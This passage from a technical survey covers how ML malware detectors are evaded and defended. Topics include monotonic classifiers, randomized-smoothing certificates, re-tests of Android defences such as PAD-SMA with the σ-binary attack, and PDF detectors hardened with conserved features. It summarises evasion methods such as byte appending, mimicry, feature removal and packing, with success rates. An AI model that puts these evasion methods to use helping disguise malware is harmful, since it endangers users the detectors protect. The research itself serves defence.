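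The non-negativity constraint has to cover every layer. Fleshman and colleagues write that non-negative weights and inputs in the last layer are enough, although they constrained every layer in their own models. The weaker condition fails because a hidden unit can compute max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its output is never negative, but it drops from 1 to 0 when a program with feature 1 gains feature 2, and if the unit has a positive weight in the last layer, the final score falls too. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Android apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the network evaded it every time when only the output layer was constrained, but none of their five attacks succeeded when all layers were. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which classifies programs by the graph of calls between their functions, likewise found that constraining one of its two parts was not enough.

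### What the guarantee costs

A monotonic detector can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a program is benign. Suppose a malicious program has features A and B, and a benign one has A, B and C. An ordinary detector can use C to tell them apart. A monotonic detector gives the benign program at least as high a score, so if it flags the malware it must flag the benign program as well. The same is true of any detector that withstands unlimited additions, however it is trained, because adding C turns the malware's feature vector into the benign program's. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how often such pairs occur, which depends on the features. Herzog and colleagues report this kind of overlap for 32% of malware when the detector uses a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, and for 3% when it can use every string in an app.

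Incer and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on 1.1 million Windows executables submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They sorted the features by how easily an attacker could change them in each direction and dropped those that were easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They rebuilt some of the others. A trusted digital signature is easy to remove and hard to obtain, so they used "not signed by this trusted signer", which the attacker can switch on but not off. They replaced a count of opened files with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the program opens at least 32. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

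Incer and colleagues trained on older files and tested on newer ones, at five different dates. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The two detectors differ in both their features and the monotonic constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

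Incer and colleagues also ran the two detectors together and flagged a file if either did. At the same five dates, the pair caught an average of 75% of malware with 1% false positives, about as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and no number of additions can hide those files. Catching the rest depends on the ordinary detector, which an attacker can evade. Microsoft has run monotonic models alongside its ordinary ones since late 2018. Microsoft says the monotonic models detect less malware overall, but that on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches.

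Fleshman and colleagues tested non-negative weights on two detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows executables, using two million files for training and 80,000 for testing. The detectors were MalConv, a neural network, and an N-gram model, a linear classifier that checks for particular six-byte sequences.

| Detector | Accuracy | Share of malware caught | Share of flagged files that were malware | Evasion by additions |
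|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 0.6% |
| N-gram | 95.5% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| N-gram, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by four to five points, mostly because more malware went undetected. MalConv's false alarm rate hardly changed, but the published figures imply that it was already about 10%, which is too high for an antivirus product. Incer and colleagues held false alarms to 1%, so the two sets of detection rates are not comparable.

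The 0.6% evasion rate, despite a guarantee of zero, comes from how MalConv handles padding. MalConv reads a fixed length of about two million bytes and fills up shorter files with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network gave the padding a small malicious weight. Appending bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence that the file was malicious. The proof is still correct, but it covers only additions, and here the attack also removed part of the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the symbol's learned values to zero during training. *Mal2GCN* cites other studies that found the non-negative MalConv vulnerable to appended bytes.

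The constraint has reduced detection performance less since 2018, at least on Android. Herzog and colleagues report that earlier kinds of detector lose between 23% and 65% of their F1 score under it. They attribute much of the loss to the network's first layer, which sums its features, so many weak signals can add up to look like a strong one. Their detector, MalSets, takes the largest value instead of the sum. An added feature can raise the largest value but never lower it, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4%, against 48.1% for the same design without the constraint and 37.5% for the unprotected network of Grosse and colleagues. Part of the improvement comes from using all of an app's strings as input.

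### Every robust detector as a monotonic one

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ask whether there is any other way to get such a guarantee, starting from the real files instead of the vectors. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ using transformations from M. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ with P ≤ P′, again with no limit on the size of the change.

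If the attacker's transformations can only increase the extracted feature values, a monotonic classifier is robust, for the reason already given. The new result is that, conversely, any robust detector is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic detector. The transformed features form a latent space, meaning that a program computes them from the original features instead of reading them directly from the file.

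The verdict of any robust detector can be treated as a feature that is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Robustness means that no transformation in M turns a 1 into a 0, so the attacker can raise this feature but not lower it. A detector that flags a program when the feature equals 1 is therefore monotonic and gives the same answers as the original. Gimenez and colleagues order programs by the detector's score instead of its verdict. This requires an extra assumption, because their definition of robustness allows a score to fall from 0.9 to 0.8 when the threshold is 0.5.

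This makes the theorem easy to prove but limits its practical use. The transformation it guarantees may be as complicated as the robust detector itself, which nobody has yet built. The theorem does establish that any robust detector can be expressed as a monotonic one, given the right features. A monotonic detector that performs poorly may therefore be using the wrong features.

Gimenez and colleagues give an example of better features. Windows programs can often replace one system function with an equivalent one, such as `CreateFile` with `CreateFileEx`. Each replacement lowers the count of one function and raises the count of the other, so the separate counts are not monotonic. Their sum does not change, so a monotonic detector can safely use it.

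Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Training pushes its linear first layer towards a non-negative output for every change that an attack makes to the features. A monotonic network then processes the result. The guarantee is exact if the attacker's transformations produce only a finite set of changes across all programs and training covers all of them. Any sequence of transformations adds up changes from this set, and because the layer is linear, its output for the total is the sum of its non-negative outputs for each change. The researchers had 1,033 examples of attacks, so they describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

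They tested it with eight automated attacks that rewrite real Windows files and keep them working. Each attack had 60 seconds per file, and they tested each detector on 200 malicious files that it had correctly flagged. Detection is measured as the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a detector that scores all malware above all benign files. EMBER is a widely used set of several thousand features. The 40 hand-picked features are ones whose values an attacker without the source code can't easily lower.

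| Features | Classifier | Detection | Malware that withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked | Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | Gradient-boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
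| EMBER, without features that the example attacks lowered | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER | ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |

The choice of features made far more difference than monotonicity, which lowered detection on the full EMBER feature set and gave no protection. The set includes histograms of the share of each byte value in a file, and adding text lowers the share of the bytes that the text doesn't contain. An attacker who only adds content therefore still lowers some features, so monotonicity's guarantee does not apply.

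With the hand-picked features, the attacks got 2 of the 200 files past the ordinary trees and none past the monotonic trees. Only the monotonic trees have a proof of robustness, but their detection rate was 16 points lower. Whether the proof is worth that loss depends on how much better future attackers will be than the eight automated ones tested, which the experiment can't show.

### Separate limits for additions and deletions

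A monotonic detector's guarantee covers any number of additions but no deletions, while a Hamming ball counts both alike. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) covers the cases in between by defining a ball with two radii. The ball contains every binary vector the attacker can reach by turning on at most rₐ features and turning off at most r_d. For the program with ten features and four present, rₐ = 2 and r_d = 1 allow 22 ways to add and 5 ways to delete, so the ball contains 110 vectors. The additions-only set of Al-Dujaili and colleagues is the ball with r_d = 0 and rₐ = 6, the number of absent features.

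Their certificate uses randomized smoothing, which can protect almost any classifier. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input can't overturn it, and the size of the majority determines how large a change the certificate covers. Because the vote relies on random samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, 99% in their experiments.

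Earlier versions of randomized smoothing for binary data flipped every feature with the same probability, which works badly on sparse vectors. For an executable with 100 of 22,761 features present, flipping each with a probability of 1% removes about one real feature and adds about 227 false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for deleting present features and another, much smaller, for adding absent ones.

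They did not test malware. Their main experiments classify scientific papers in a citation network, where each paper has a binary vector of features. These are the average radii that they could certify against changes to the vectors:

| Probability of adding | Probability of deleting | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
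| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Using separate probabilities for additions and deletions improved both certified radii, but the deletion radius grew much more. Malware detectors need the opposite, because attackers can add features easily but find deletions hard. A certificate for five additions would not have stopped the attack that appended strings from a computer game. Smoothing does cover some deletions, though, while a monotonic detector has no guarantee against them.

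### Removal, replacement and re-encoding

An additions-only threat model assumes that an attacker can't remove anything without breaking the malware. This is often roughly true of a single feature but rarely exactly true.

In a removal attack, the attacker deletes a suspicious feature that the malware does not need. A single removal may defeat a monotonic detector, because nothing prevents removals from lowering its score. Removal also defeated Podschwadt and Takabi's adversarially trained network. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible but leave them out of scope. They consider it an open problem to remove malicious features from a working app without breaking it.

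Replacing a feature with an equivalent one, as with the two system functions, is one deletion and one addition in the feature vector. The designer of the features can sometimes anticipate such replacements. Incer and colleagues noticed that an attacker can easily load a library while the program runs instead of declaring it in the file, so they merged the two kinds of import into one feature. They also dropped the names of mutexes, which some malware uses to avoid infecting a computer twice, because an attacker can change those names at will.

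Re-encoding is the hardest case. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it starts. The program behaves as before, but most of the features that a detector could read from the file disappear. This one easy operation can change thousands of positions in the vector, nearly all in the forbidden direction. Incer and colleagues used a single feature for the presence of any packer, along with features that VirusTotal records while the program runs, which packing doesn't hide. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of a running program's behaviour, so that extra activity can only raise the score. But Gimenez and colleagues point out that malware can check whether it is running in a test environment and hold back its harmful behaviour, which keeps the evidence out of the log.

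For raw bytes, some later certificates cover deletions and substitutions as well as insertions, but only up to a numerical budget. Fleshman and colleagues instead defend the additions-only model by arguing that attackers use additions because they take little effort and work, so a detector that blocks them forces attackers to put more effort into rewriting or packing their malware. The extra effort depends on the tools available. Packers are standard tools for malware authors, and an attacker who already uses one may need almost no extra effort.

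## Eight Android defences tested at every budget

Grosse and colleagues tested their networks at a single budget. Researchers can cover every budget by finding the fewest changes that get each malicious app past the detector. The attack success rate at budget k is then the share of apps that need k changes or fewer. Mostafa Jafari and Alireza Shameli-Sendi did this for eight Android detectors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. One detector was an ordinary neural network and the other seven were published defences.

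The tests used Malscan, a collection of 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. Each app became a vector of 10,000 DREBIN-style yes/no features. These exclude features that are easy to alter, such as package names, so ten changes probably take an attacker more work than they did in 2016, when app components made up most of the available features. The attacker knows everything about the detector.

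### What rounding does to an attack

Gradient searches pass through fractional values, and a feature that ends at 0.1 must be set to 0 or 1 before the vector can describe an app. The effect of this step depends on the norm the search minimises.

Suppose a linear detector scores a malicious app 1 point above the threshold, and adding any of 100 absent features would lower the score by 0.1. The attack with the smallest L2 norm raises all 100 features from 0 to 0.1. This lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, with an L2 norm of √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Adding ten features also lowers the score by 1, but has an L2 norm of √10, about 3.2, so an L2 search returns the first solution. Deterministic rounding at 0.5 then sets every 0.1 back to 0, which restores the original app. Randomized rounding adds ten features on average, and at least the necessary ten in about 55% of draws.

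Jafari and Shameli-Sendi propose prioritized rounding, which uses the fractional result only as a ranking. It starts from the original vector, sorts the features by how far the search moved them, and flips them one at a time in that order. It runs the detector after every flip and stops as soon as the label is benign. In the example it stops after ten flips. (The text says the order also reflects each feature's importance to the detector, but the pseudocode sorts by distance alone.)

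They tried it on the outputs of two existing attacks, one minimising L2 and the other L0. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no limit on the number of changes. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are adversarially trained networks, and PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second model.

| Detector | L2 attack, best older rounding | L2 attack, prioritized | L0 attack, best older rounding | L0 attack, prioritized |
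|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 49.45 | 100 | 94.88 | 100 |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.10 | 68.36 | 78.64 | 85.95 |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.18 | 65.37 | 81.31 | 92.56 |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25 | 36.82 | 69.91 | 79.64 |

With the older rounding, an undefended network seemed to withstand half of the L2 attacks. Better rounding improves the L2 attack the most, but it is still much less effective than the L0 attack against every defended network.

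### A smooth count of changed features

The number of changed features is hard to minimise by gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the first tiny change and is flat everywhere else. The L0 attack in the table, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *σ-zero*, replaces the count with a smooth function. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi use the same function as a stand-in for Hamming distance:

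d̃(x, x + δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here σ is a small positive number. An unchanged feature contributes 0 and a fully flipped one contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, even a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91. In the example above, moving 100 features by 0.1 contributes 90.9 in total, while ten complete flips contribute 9.99. The lower total now steers the search toward the ten flips, which survive rounding.

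Their attack, σ-binary, minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the detector's malicious score minus its benign score, plus a penalty if a second model would flag the input. The second is d̃ divided by the number of features, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The attack resets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the current point evades the detector, to find solutions with fewer changes, and lowers it otherwise. It also varies how far past the decision boundary it aims, because rounding can push a point that has only just crossed the boundary back to the malicious side. For each of 3,104 malicious test apps, the researchers ran up to 10,000 steps and kept the binary solution with the fewest flips.

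### The curves and their crossing

Five of the defences include an adversary detector, a second model that flags inputs that look tampered with. In the figures below, the defender treats every flagged app as malicious. The columns for 10, 50 and unlimited changes give attack success in percent. The median is the number of changes in a typical successful attack.

| Detector | Protection | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | No limit | Median | False alarms, no attack (%) |
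|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | none | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 3.13 |
| KDE | adversary detector | 93.07 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5.53 |
| DLA | adversary detector | 91.20 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4.28 |
| DNN+ | adversary detector | 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 6.22 |
| ICNN | adversary detector | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 10.63 |
| AT-rFGSM | adversarial training with randomized rounding | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 | 6.45 |
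| AT-MaxMA | adversarial training with a mixture of attacks | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 | 9.61 |
| PAD-SMA | adversarial training and adversary detector | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 | 10.43 |

The four defences that rely on an adversary detector alone are hardly better than no defence. More than 90% of attacks on them succeed within ten changes, and all of them within 20. (The abstract says "fewer than 10", but the paper's definition of the measure includes attacks with exactly ten.)

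Among the other three, the best defence depends on the budget. AT-MaxMA is clearly ahead at 10 changes and leads PAD-SMA by almost 25 percentage points at 50. With no limit, PAD-SMA leads by two points, or about 64 of the 3,104 apps. The median number of changes in a successful attack gives another point on each curve. The median is 30 for AT-MaxMA, where its curve is at about 48%, and 13 for PAD-SMA, where its curve is at about 47%.

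Whether a defence works at all also depends on the budget. AT-MaxMA stops three quarters of attacks at 10 changes, a third at 50 and 3% with no limit. A curve can show the results at every budget, but someone still has to decide which budgets are realistic for attackers, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi don't tie 10 or 50 to anything an attacker would find difficult.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) condenses the curve of robust accuracy against budget into the area under it, and uses that area to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a more effective attack. A ranking of defences by area would still depend on the largest budget plotted. AT-MaxMA would probably rank first if the plot stopped at 50 changes, and PAD-SMA would probably rank first if it ran to all 10,000, because a two-point lead over thousands of budgets outweighs a larger lead over the first few dozen.

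*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) acknowledges that the measured curve is also only an estimate, because an attack may miss perturbations that would have worked within the budget.

### A larger budget or a stronger attack

An attack's success rate can rise because the attacker may change more features or because the search makes better use of the allowed changes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* separates these effects by plotting one curve against the budget and another against the attack's strength, measured in search steps or queries to the model.

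Linear detectors show the effect of the budget by itself, because their gradient is the same everywhere and the attacker's search can't stall in a misleading region. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), a linear detector with DREBIN features had a robust accuracy of 58% when the attacker could add 5 objects to an app and 0% when the attacker could add 25.

PAD-SMA shows the effect of a stronger attack. Its designers, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, reported an accuracy of at least 83.45% on attacked Malscan malware, which means that at most 16.55% of attacks succeeded. They set no limit on the number of changes. The 94.56% that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured was also without a limit, so the budget can't explain the difference. Several attacks appear in both papers:

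| Attack on PAD-SMA, no limit on changes | Success in 2023 (%) | Success in the 2025 re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with L1 steps | 15.13 | 69.14 |
| PGD with L2 steps | 4.10 | 79.90 |
| PGD with L∞ steps | 0.55 | 75.52 |
| Mimicry | 46.32 | 67.20 |
| σ-binary | not yet published | 94.56 |

The norms in the first three rows only determine the direction of each step and set no budget. The 2023 versions took 100 to 500 steps, while the re-test took 10,000, tuned the settings for each defence and used prioritized rounding for the L2 and L∞ versions. Because the re-test changed all of these together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. The two teams' trained networks also differed, but the undefended network's accuracy was 97.70% in 2023 and 97.38% in the re-test, a small difference compared with gaps of 50 to 75 points.

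The 2023 figure of 16.55% leaves out mimicry, in which the attacker makes the malware resemble a benign app and does not need to know the network's parameters. With 30 benign apps to imitate, mimicry succeeded 46.32% of the time. An attacker who knows every parameter should not do worse than one who copies benign apps, so the gradient searches were probably already failing in the 2023 tests.

A third factor is what the attacker knows. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran σ-binary against PAD-SMA without accounting for its adversary detector, every attacked app got past the malware classifier, but the detector flagged 96.68% of them, so the attack success rate was 3.32%. The rate was 94.56% when the attacker knew about both models.

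### PAD's learned measure of perturbation

Li and colleagues rejected small-norm budgets because altered malware can keep working after large changes. They replaced the norm with a measure learned from data. A second network gives each vector x′ a score ψ(x′), which is low for vectors that resemble ordinary apps. The cost of a perturbation is

C(x′) = max(0, ψ(x′) − τ)

where τ is a threshold that about 95% of ordinary apps stay below. The original program x does not appear in the formula. An attacker who changes 500 features and ends up with an ordinary-looking vector pays nothing, while one who changes five and ends up with a strange vector pays. The threshold does the job of ε, and it has a clear practical meaning: raising it lets more attackers through, and lowering it flags more honest apps. Grosse and colleagues had chosen their budget so that an altered app would stay within the ordinary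 range, but nothing in their detector checked for that. PAD does check.

During adversarial training, the attacker looks for the vector that maximises

F(x′) − λψ(x′)

where F is the malware classifier's loss and λ weighs the penalty for looking unusual. The only other constraint is a lower and upper limit on each feature. The design makes ψ convex, or bowl-shaped, so subtracting enough of it from a smooth F leaves a function with a single peak. A gradient search can then climb to the best attack without getting stuck on a lower one. Li and colleagues prove that after T steps on d features, the remaining gap to the best attack is at most the original gap times

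exp(−(T/d) · r)

where r depends on how strongly the two functions curve and cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the factor is at least exp(−0.01), or 0.99. The theorem thus guarantees only that the search has closed about 1% of the gap, although it may do much better in practice. The proof also assumes the single peak, and on Malscan the measured curvature did not fully match that assumption.

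The learned measure seems to work better against large changes than small ones. In the 2023 tests, L∞ steps, which alter many features at once, succeeded 0.55% of the time, while the greedy attack of Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time, succeeded 14.74% of the time. One likely reason is that the tampered vectors used to train ψ had at least half of their entries, chosen at random, set to the maximum value, so they were very different from an app with four changed features. The ICNN defence uses this second network without adversarial training, and at a budget of 10 it did exactly as badly as the undefended network. Adversarial training helped, but attacks in the re-test still evaded PAD-SMA with a median of 13 changes.

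Li and colleagues also rebuilt real apps, which the re-test did not. They used three attacks to alter almost all of the 1,100 malicious apps in their DREBIN test set and about 2,790 of 3,100 from Malscan. Most of the rest were packed apps that their tool could not take apart. To check that the altered apps still worked, they sampled 100, ran them with random input and compared their activity before and after the change. In the DREBIN sample, 89 apps could be installed and 80 passed this check unaltered. After the attacks, between 65 and 68 passed. Some changes failed Android's code verification, and some apps stopped with an error after detecting that a function had been renamed.

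They then compared PAD-SMA with commercial scanners on the rebuilt malware. It did worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32, about as well as Microsoft, and better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo. The comparison favours the scanners, because the attacker knew PAD-SMA's features but not theirs. Mimicry remained the most effective of the three attacks against PAD-SMA.

### Removals and rebuilt apps

Many Android studies allow attackers only to add features, as Grosse and colleagues did. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) follows the same rule and also gives a practical reason to limit the number of additions: a defender can ignore features from code that never runs, so an attacker may find it difficult to inject many.

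The re-test appears to allow some removals. Its rounding rule sets a feature to 0 if the search lowered it, and its formulas give every feature a lower and an upper limit. A present feature with a lower limit of 1 can't be removed, but the paper doesn't list the limits. The re-test takes its features and its method of mapping vectors back to apps from earlier work, including PAD. In PAD, the attacker can add manifest features but never remove them, and can add API calls or hide some existing ones through reflection, a Java mechanism that looks up a function by name while the app runs. Hiding a call can also switch on side-effect features that record reflection. If the re-test follows the same rules, its Hamming distance counts a hidden call the same as an added permission, although hiding a call takes more work and is more likely to break the app.

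The missing limits also make the right-hand end of the curves hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues advise that an unbounded attack should always reach 100% success, if only by turning the input into a real member of the other class, and that a lower figure means someone is applying the attack incorrectly. This would hold for malware too if the attacker could remove any feature, since they could copy the feature vector of a benign app that the detector accepts. The 5.44% of attacks that failed against PAD-SMA would then be failures of the search. If some features can't be removed, part of that malware may be unable to evade the detector, just as detected malware can't evade a monotonic detector by only adding features.

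Jafari and Shameli-Sendi work entirely in feature space and use an approximate mapping to turn their vectors back into apps, so some of the changes they count as successes may not correspond to a working app. PAD's rebuilt apps suggest that the share of such cases could be noticeable, though attacks that change only a few features probably break fewer apps. Li and colleagues ignore dependencies between features in training, which is cautious for a defender because a detector that withstands the best unrestricted attack also withstands the best realistic one. In a test of a defence, the same simplification can make the attacker look stronger than a real one.

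## PDF files: norm-based training against attacks on real documents

A defence that withstands altered feature vectors may not stop altered files. Tong, Li and colleagues tested this for PDF malware in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017, final version 2019). They trained detectors against an attacker who changes feature vectors and is penalised for each change, then attacked the detectors with real PDFs that were still harmful.

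### Paths and counts

A PDF file has a header with the format version, a body with the content, a cross-reference table that lists where each piece of the body begins, and a trailer that points to that table. The body consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, which can refer to one another. A program can turn the document into a tree by following these references from the root object and keeping only the shortest route to each object. That route is the object's structural path. For example, the path `/OpenAction/JS` leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file.

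Structure-based detectors record which paths a document contains. SL2013 has 6,087 yes/no features, one for each of the most common paths in a collection of 658,763 PDF files. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same or nearly the same thing, which leaves 961 features in the version that Tong and colleagues used. PDFRate is a content-based detector whose features include the file's size and counts of particular keywords. Of its 202 features, 135 are publicly documented.

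Tong and colleagues built two versions of PDFRate from those 135 features. The real-valued version expresses each feature in standard deviations from its average. The binarized version replaces every nonzero value with 1, so it records whether a keyword occurs but not how often. All four detectors were support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They learned from the same 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign files.

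### A price on each changed feature

The attacker in feature space has no fixed budget. Starting from the vector x_M of a malicious file, the attacker looks for the vector x that minimises

Q(x) = f(x) + λ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,i)²

where f is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious files. The sum is the squared L2 distance. For binary features it equals the Hamming distance, so λ is the price of one flipped feature, and a flip is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ. (In PAD, the Android defence, λ weighed how unusual a vector looked.)

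This price implies a limit. The attacker can always leave the file alone, which gives a total of f(x_M). A vector with d flipped features is an improvement only if f(x) + λd is smaller, which means

d < (f(x_M) − f(x)) / λ

If the score can fall by at most 2, the attacker makes fewer than 40 flips at λ = 0.05 and fewer than 400 at λ = 0.005, the two values Tong and colleagues tried. The budget is soft because the limit depends on the file and the detector. Dalvi's spammer reasoned the same way, but a fixed gain limited the spammer's changes. This attacker also keeps making changes after crossing the decision boundary, as long as they lower the score by more than λ per flip.

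Neither value of λ reflects how hard a change is for a malware author to make. The researchers used 0.005 in most experiments because it seemed to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered files.

Adversarial training used the best attack found for each malicious training file, with a new search after each round. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, in either direction, until no single change helps, then restarts from other random points.

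### Training on vectors, testing on files

The real attack was EvadeML, an existing tool that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It has access to the detector's score but not its parameters. It runs each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious software, and accepts only files that still behave maliciously. It also limits the search to 20 generations of 48 variants per round, but it does not limit the distance between the altered file and the original.

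For comparison, the researchers trained detectors on EvadeML's own output. They ran the attack on 40 malicious files, added the results to the training data and repeated this for about ten rounds. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 100 other malicious files, so each percentage point is one file.

| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on EvadeML's files |
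|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, binarized | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on altered feature vectors stopped every attack on the real-valued PDFRate, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded against SL2013 and Hidost. The files, type of classifier and attack were the same in all three cases, so the difference probably comes from the features.

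One reason may be that the same λ allows different amounts of change in the two feature spaces. Moving all 135 of PDFRate's standardised features by one standard deviation gives a penalty of 135 × 0.005 = 0.675 and takes the vector a long way across the range of ordinary files. On SL2013, flipping 135 of the 6,087 features gives the same penalty. The attacker may therefore have explored much more of PDFRate's feature space and shown the detector a wider range of attacks during training.

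Structural paths also depend on where an object sits in the document. Moving a script turns off the feature for its old path, and if the new path is not among the 6,087, the script no longer appears in the detector's features. Tong and colleagues suspect that this makes structure-based detectors inherently difficult to harden.

They called the result for the binarized PDFRate a great surprise. A likely explanation is that inserting objects raises many counts, which affects the real-valued detector, but leaves a binary feature that is already 1 unchanged. The binarized detector is affected only if a keyword appears for the first time or disappears altogether. Discarding the counts therefore protected against EvadeML as well as adversarial training did.

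### What a lower price costs on clean files

A lower λ allows a stronger attacker during training. For SL2013, reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.005 made the detector only slightly more robust but clearly worse on unaltered files. The area under its ROC curve stayed above 99%, but this measure averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high for any antivirus product.

Training on altered vectors reduced detection most at low false alarm rates, which matter most in practice. Hidost caught considerably less malware at false alarm rates below 1%, as did the real-valued PDFRate below about 1.5%. Detectors trained on EvadeML's files were nearly as good on clean files as the original detectors. An attacker that alters vectors directly can reach points that no working malware occupies, and a detector trained to classify those points as malicious may also flag benign files nearby.

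### No-ops and single deletions

Tong and colleagues argue that a norm doesn't measure whether malware still works. An attacker can insert many no-ops, code that does nothing, and move the file a large distance from the original without affecting its malicious function. Removing a single JavaScript tag is a minimal change by any norm, but it may make the file harmless.

In SL2013's feature space, adding 400 harmless paths gives an L2 distance of 20 and a penalty of 2 at λ = 0.005, while deleting `/OpenAction/JS` gives a distance of 1 and a penalty of 0.005. If both changes lowered the score equally, the norm-based attacker would choose the deletion, even though it would disarm a real attacker's malware. No value of λ or ε corrects this, because raising the limit to allow more harmless additions also allows additional destructive changes.

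### Features that malware needs

Their remedy is to keep the norm but fix a few features. They call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it alone without breaking the malicious function. They find these features by experiment:

1. They delete each object from a malicious file in turn and run what is left in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the feature for that object's path is not conserved. They also record which other paths disappear with it.
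2. They replace each remaining candidate with an object from a benign file and run the result. If the malicious behaviour survives, they take the feature off the list.
3. They merge the lists from many malicious files. They drop a feature, and the paths that depend on it, if the files that didn't need it are at least three times as numerous as the files that did.

SL2013 has 8 conserved features, Hidost has 7 and the binarized PDFRate has 4. The definition of a conserved feature applies only to binary vectors, so the method doesn't cover the real-valued PDFRate. Several of SL2013's eight are paths to JavaScript, but another is `/Pages`, which benign documents also have.

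Conserved features are not necessarily the ones that best separate malware from benign files. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. They point out that many statistical clues come from laziness, such as malware authors leaving the author field empty, and are easy to change.

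The eight features were not enough for a practical detector. A classifier that used only these features withstood every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false alarm rate of 4%.

Tong and colleagues therefore went back to the full vectors and required the attacker to keep xᵢ = x_M,i for every conserved feature i. This constraint fixes only 8 of the 6,087 features and lets the attacker add or remove any of the others under the usual penalty, whereas the additions-only model of Al-Dujaili and colleagues prevents the attacker from removing any feature that the malware has.

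With that rule, robust accuracy against EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Both also performed better on clean files, probably because the training data no longer included disarmed files labelled as malware. The binarized PDFRate was already fully robust without the rule, but adding it improved performance on clean files.

The result depends heavily on which features are fixed. When the researchers fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, as a human expert might, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no fixed features. The researchers call the evidence on small variations in the list mixed. A gap of 47 points between two reasonable lists is larger than most differences between budgets.

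### Attacks that were not part of the training

Training SL2013 and Hidost on files generated by EvadeML protected them almost completely when the attacker also used EvadeML. Tong and colleagues then tested the retrained detectors against five other attacks.

Reverse mimicry starts with a benign document and inserts a malicious script. The norm-based model measures distance from a malicious original, so its budget doesn't describe this attacker. The table gives the percentage of 376 reverse-mimicry files that each detector caught.

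| Detector | Trained on EvadeML's files | Trained on altered vectors | Altered vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 25 | 69 | 89 |
| Hidost | 28 | 47 | 97 |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 32 | 100 | not defined |
| PDFRate, binarized | 97 | 98 | 100 |

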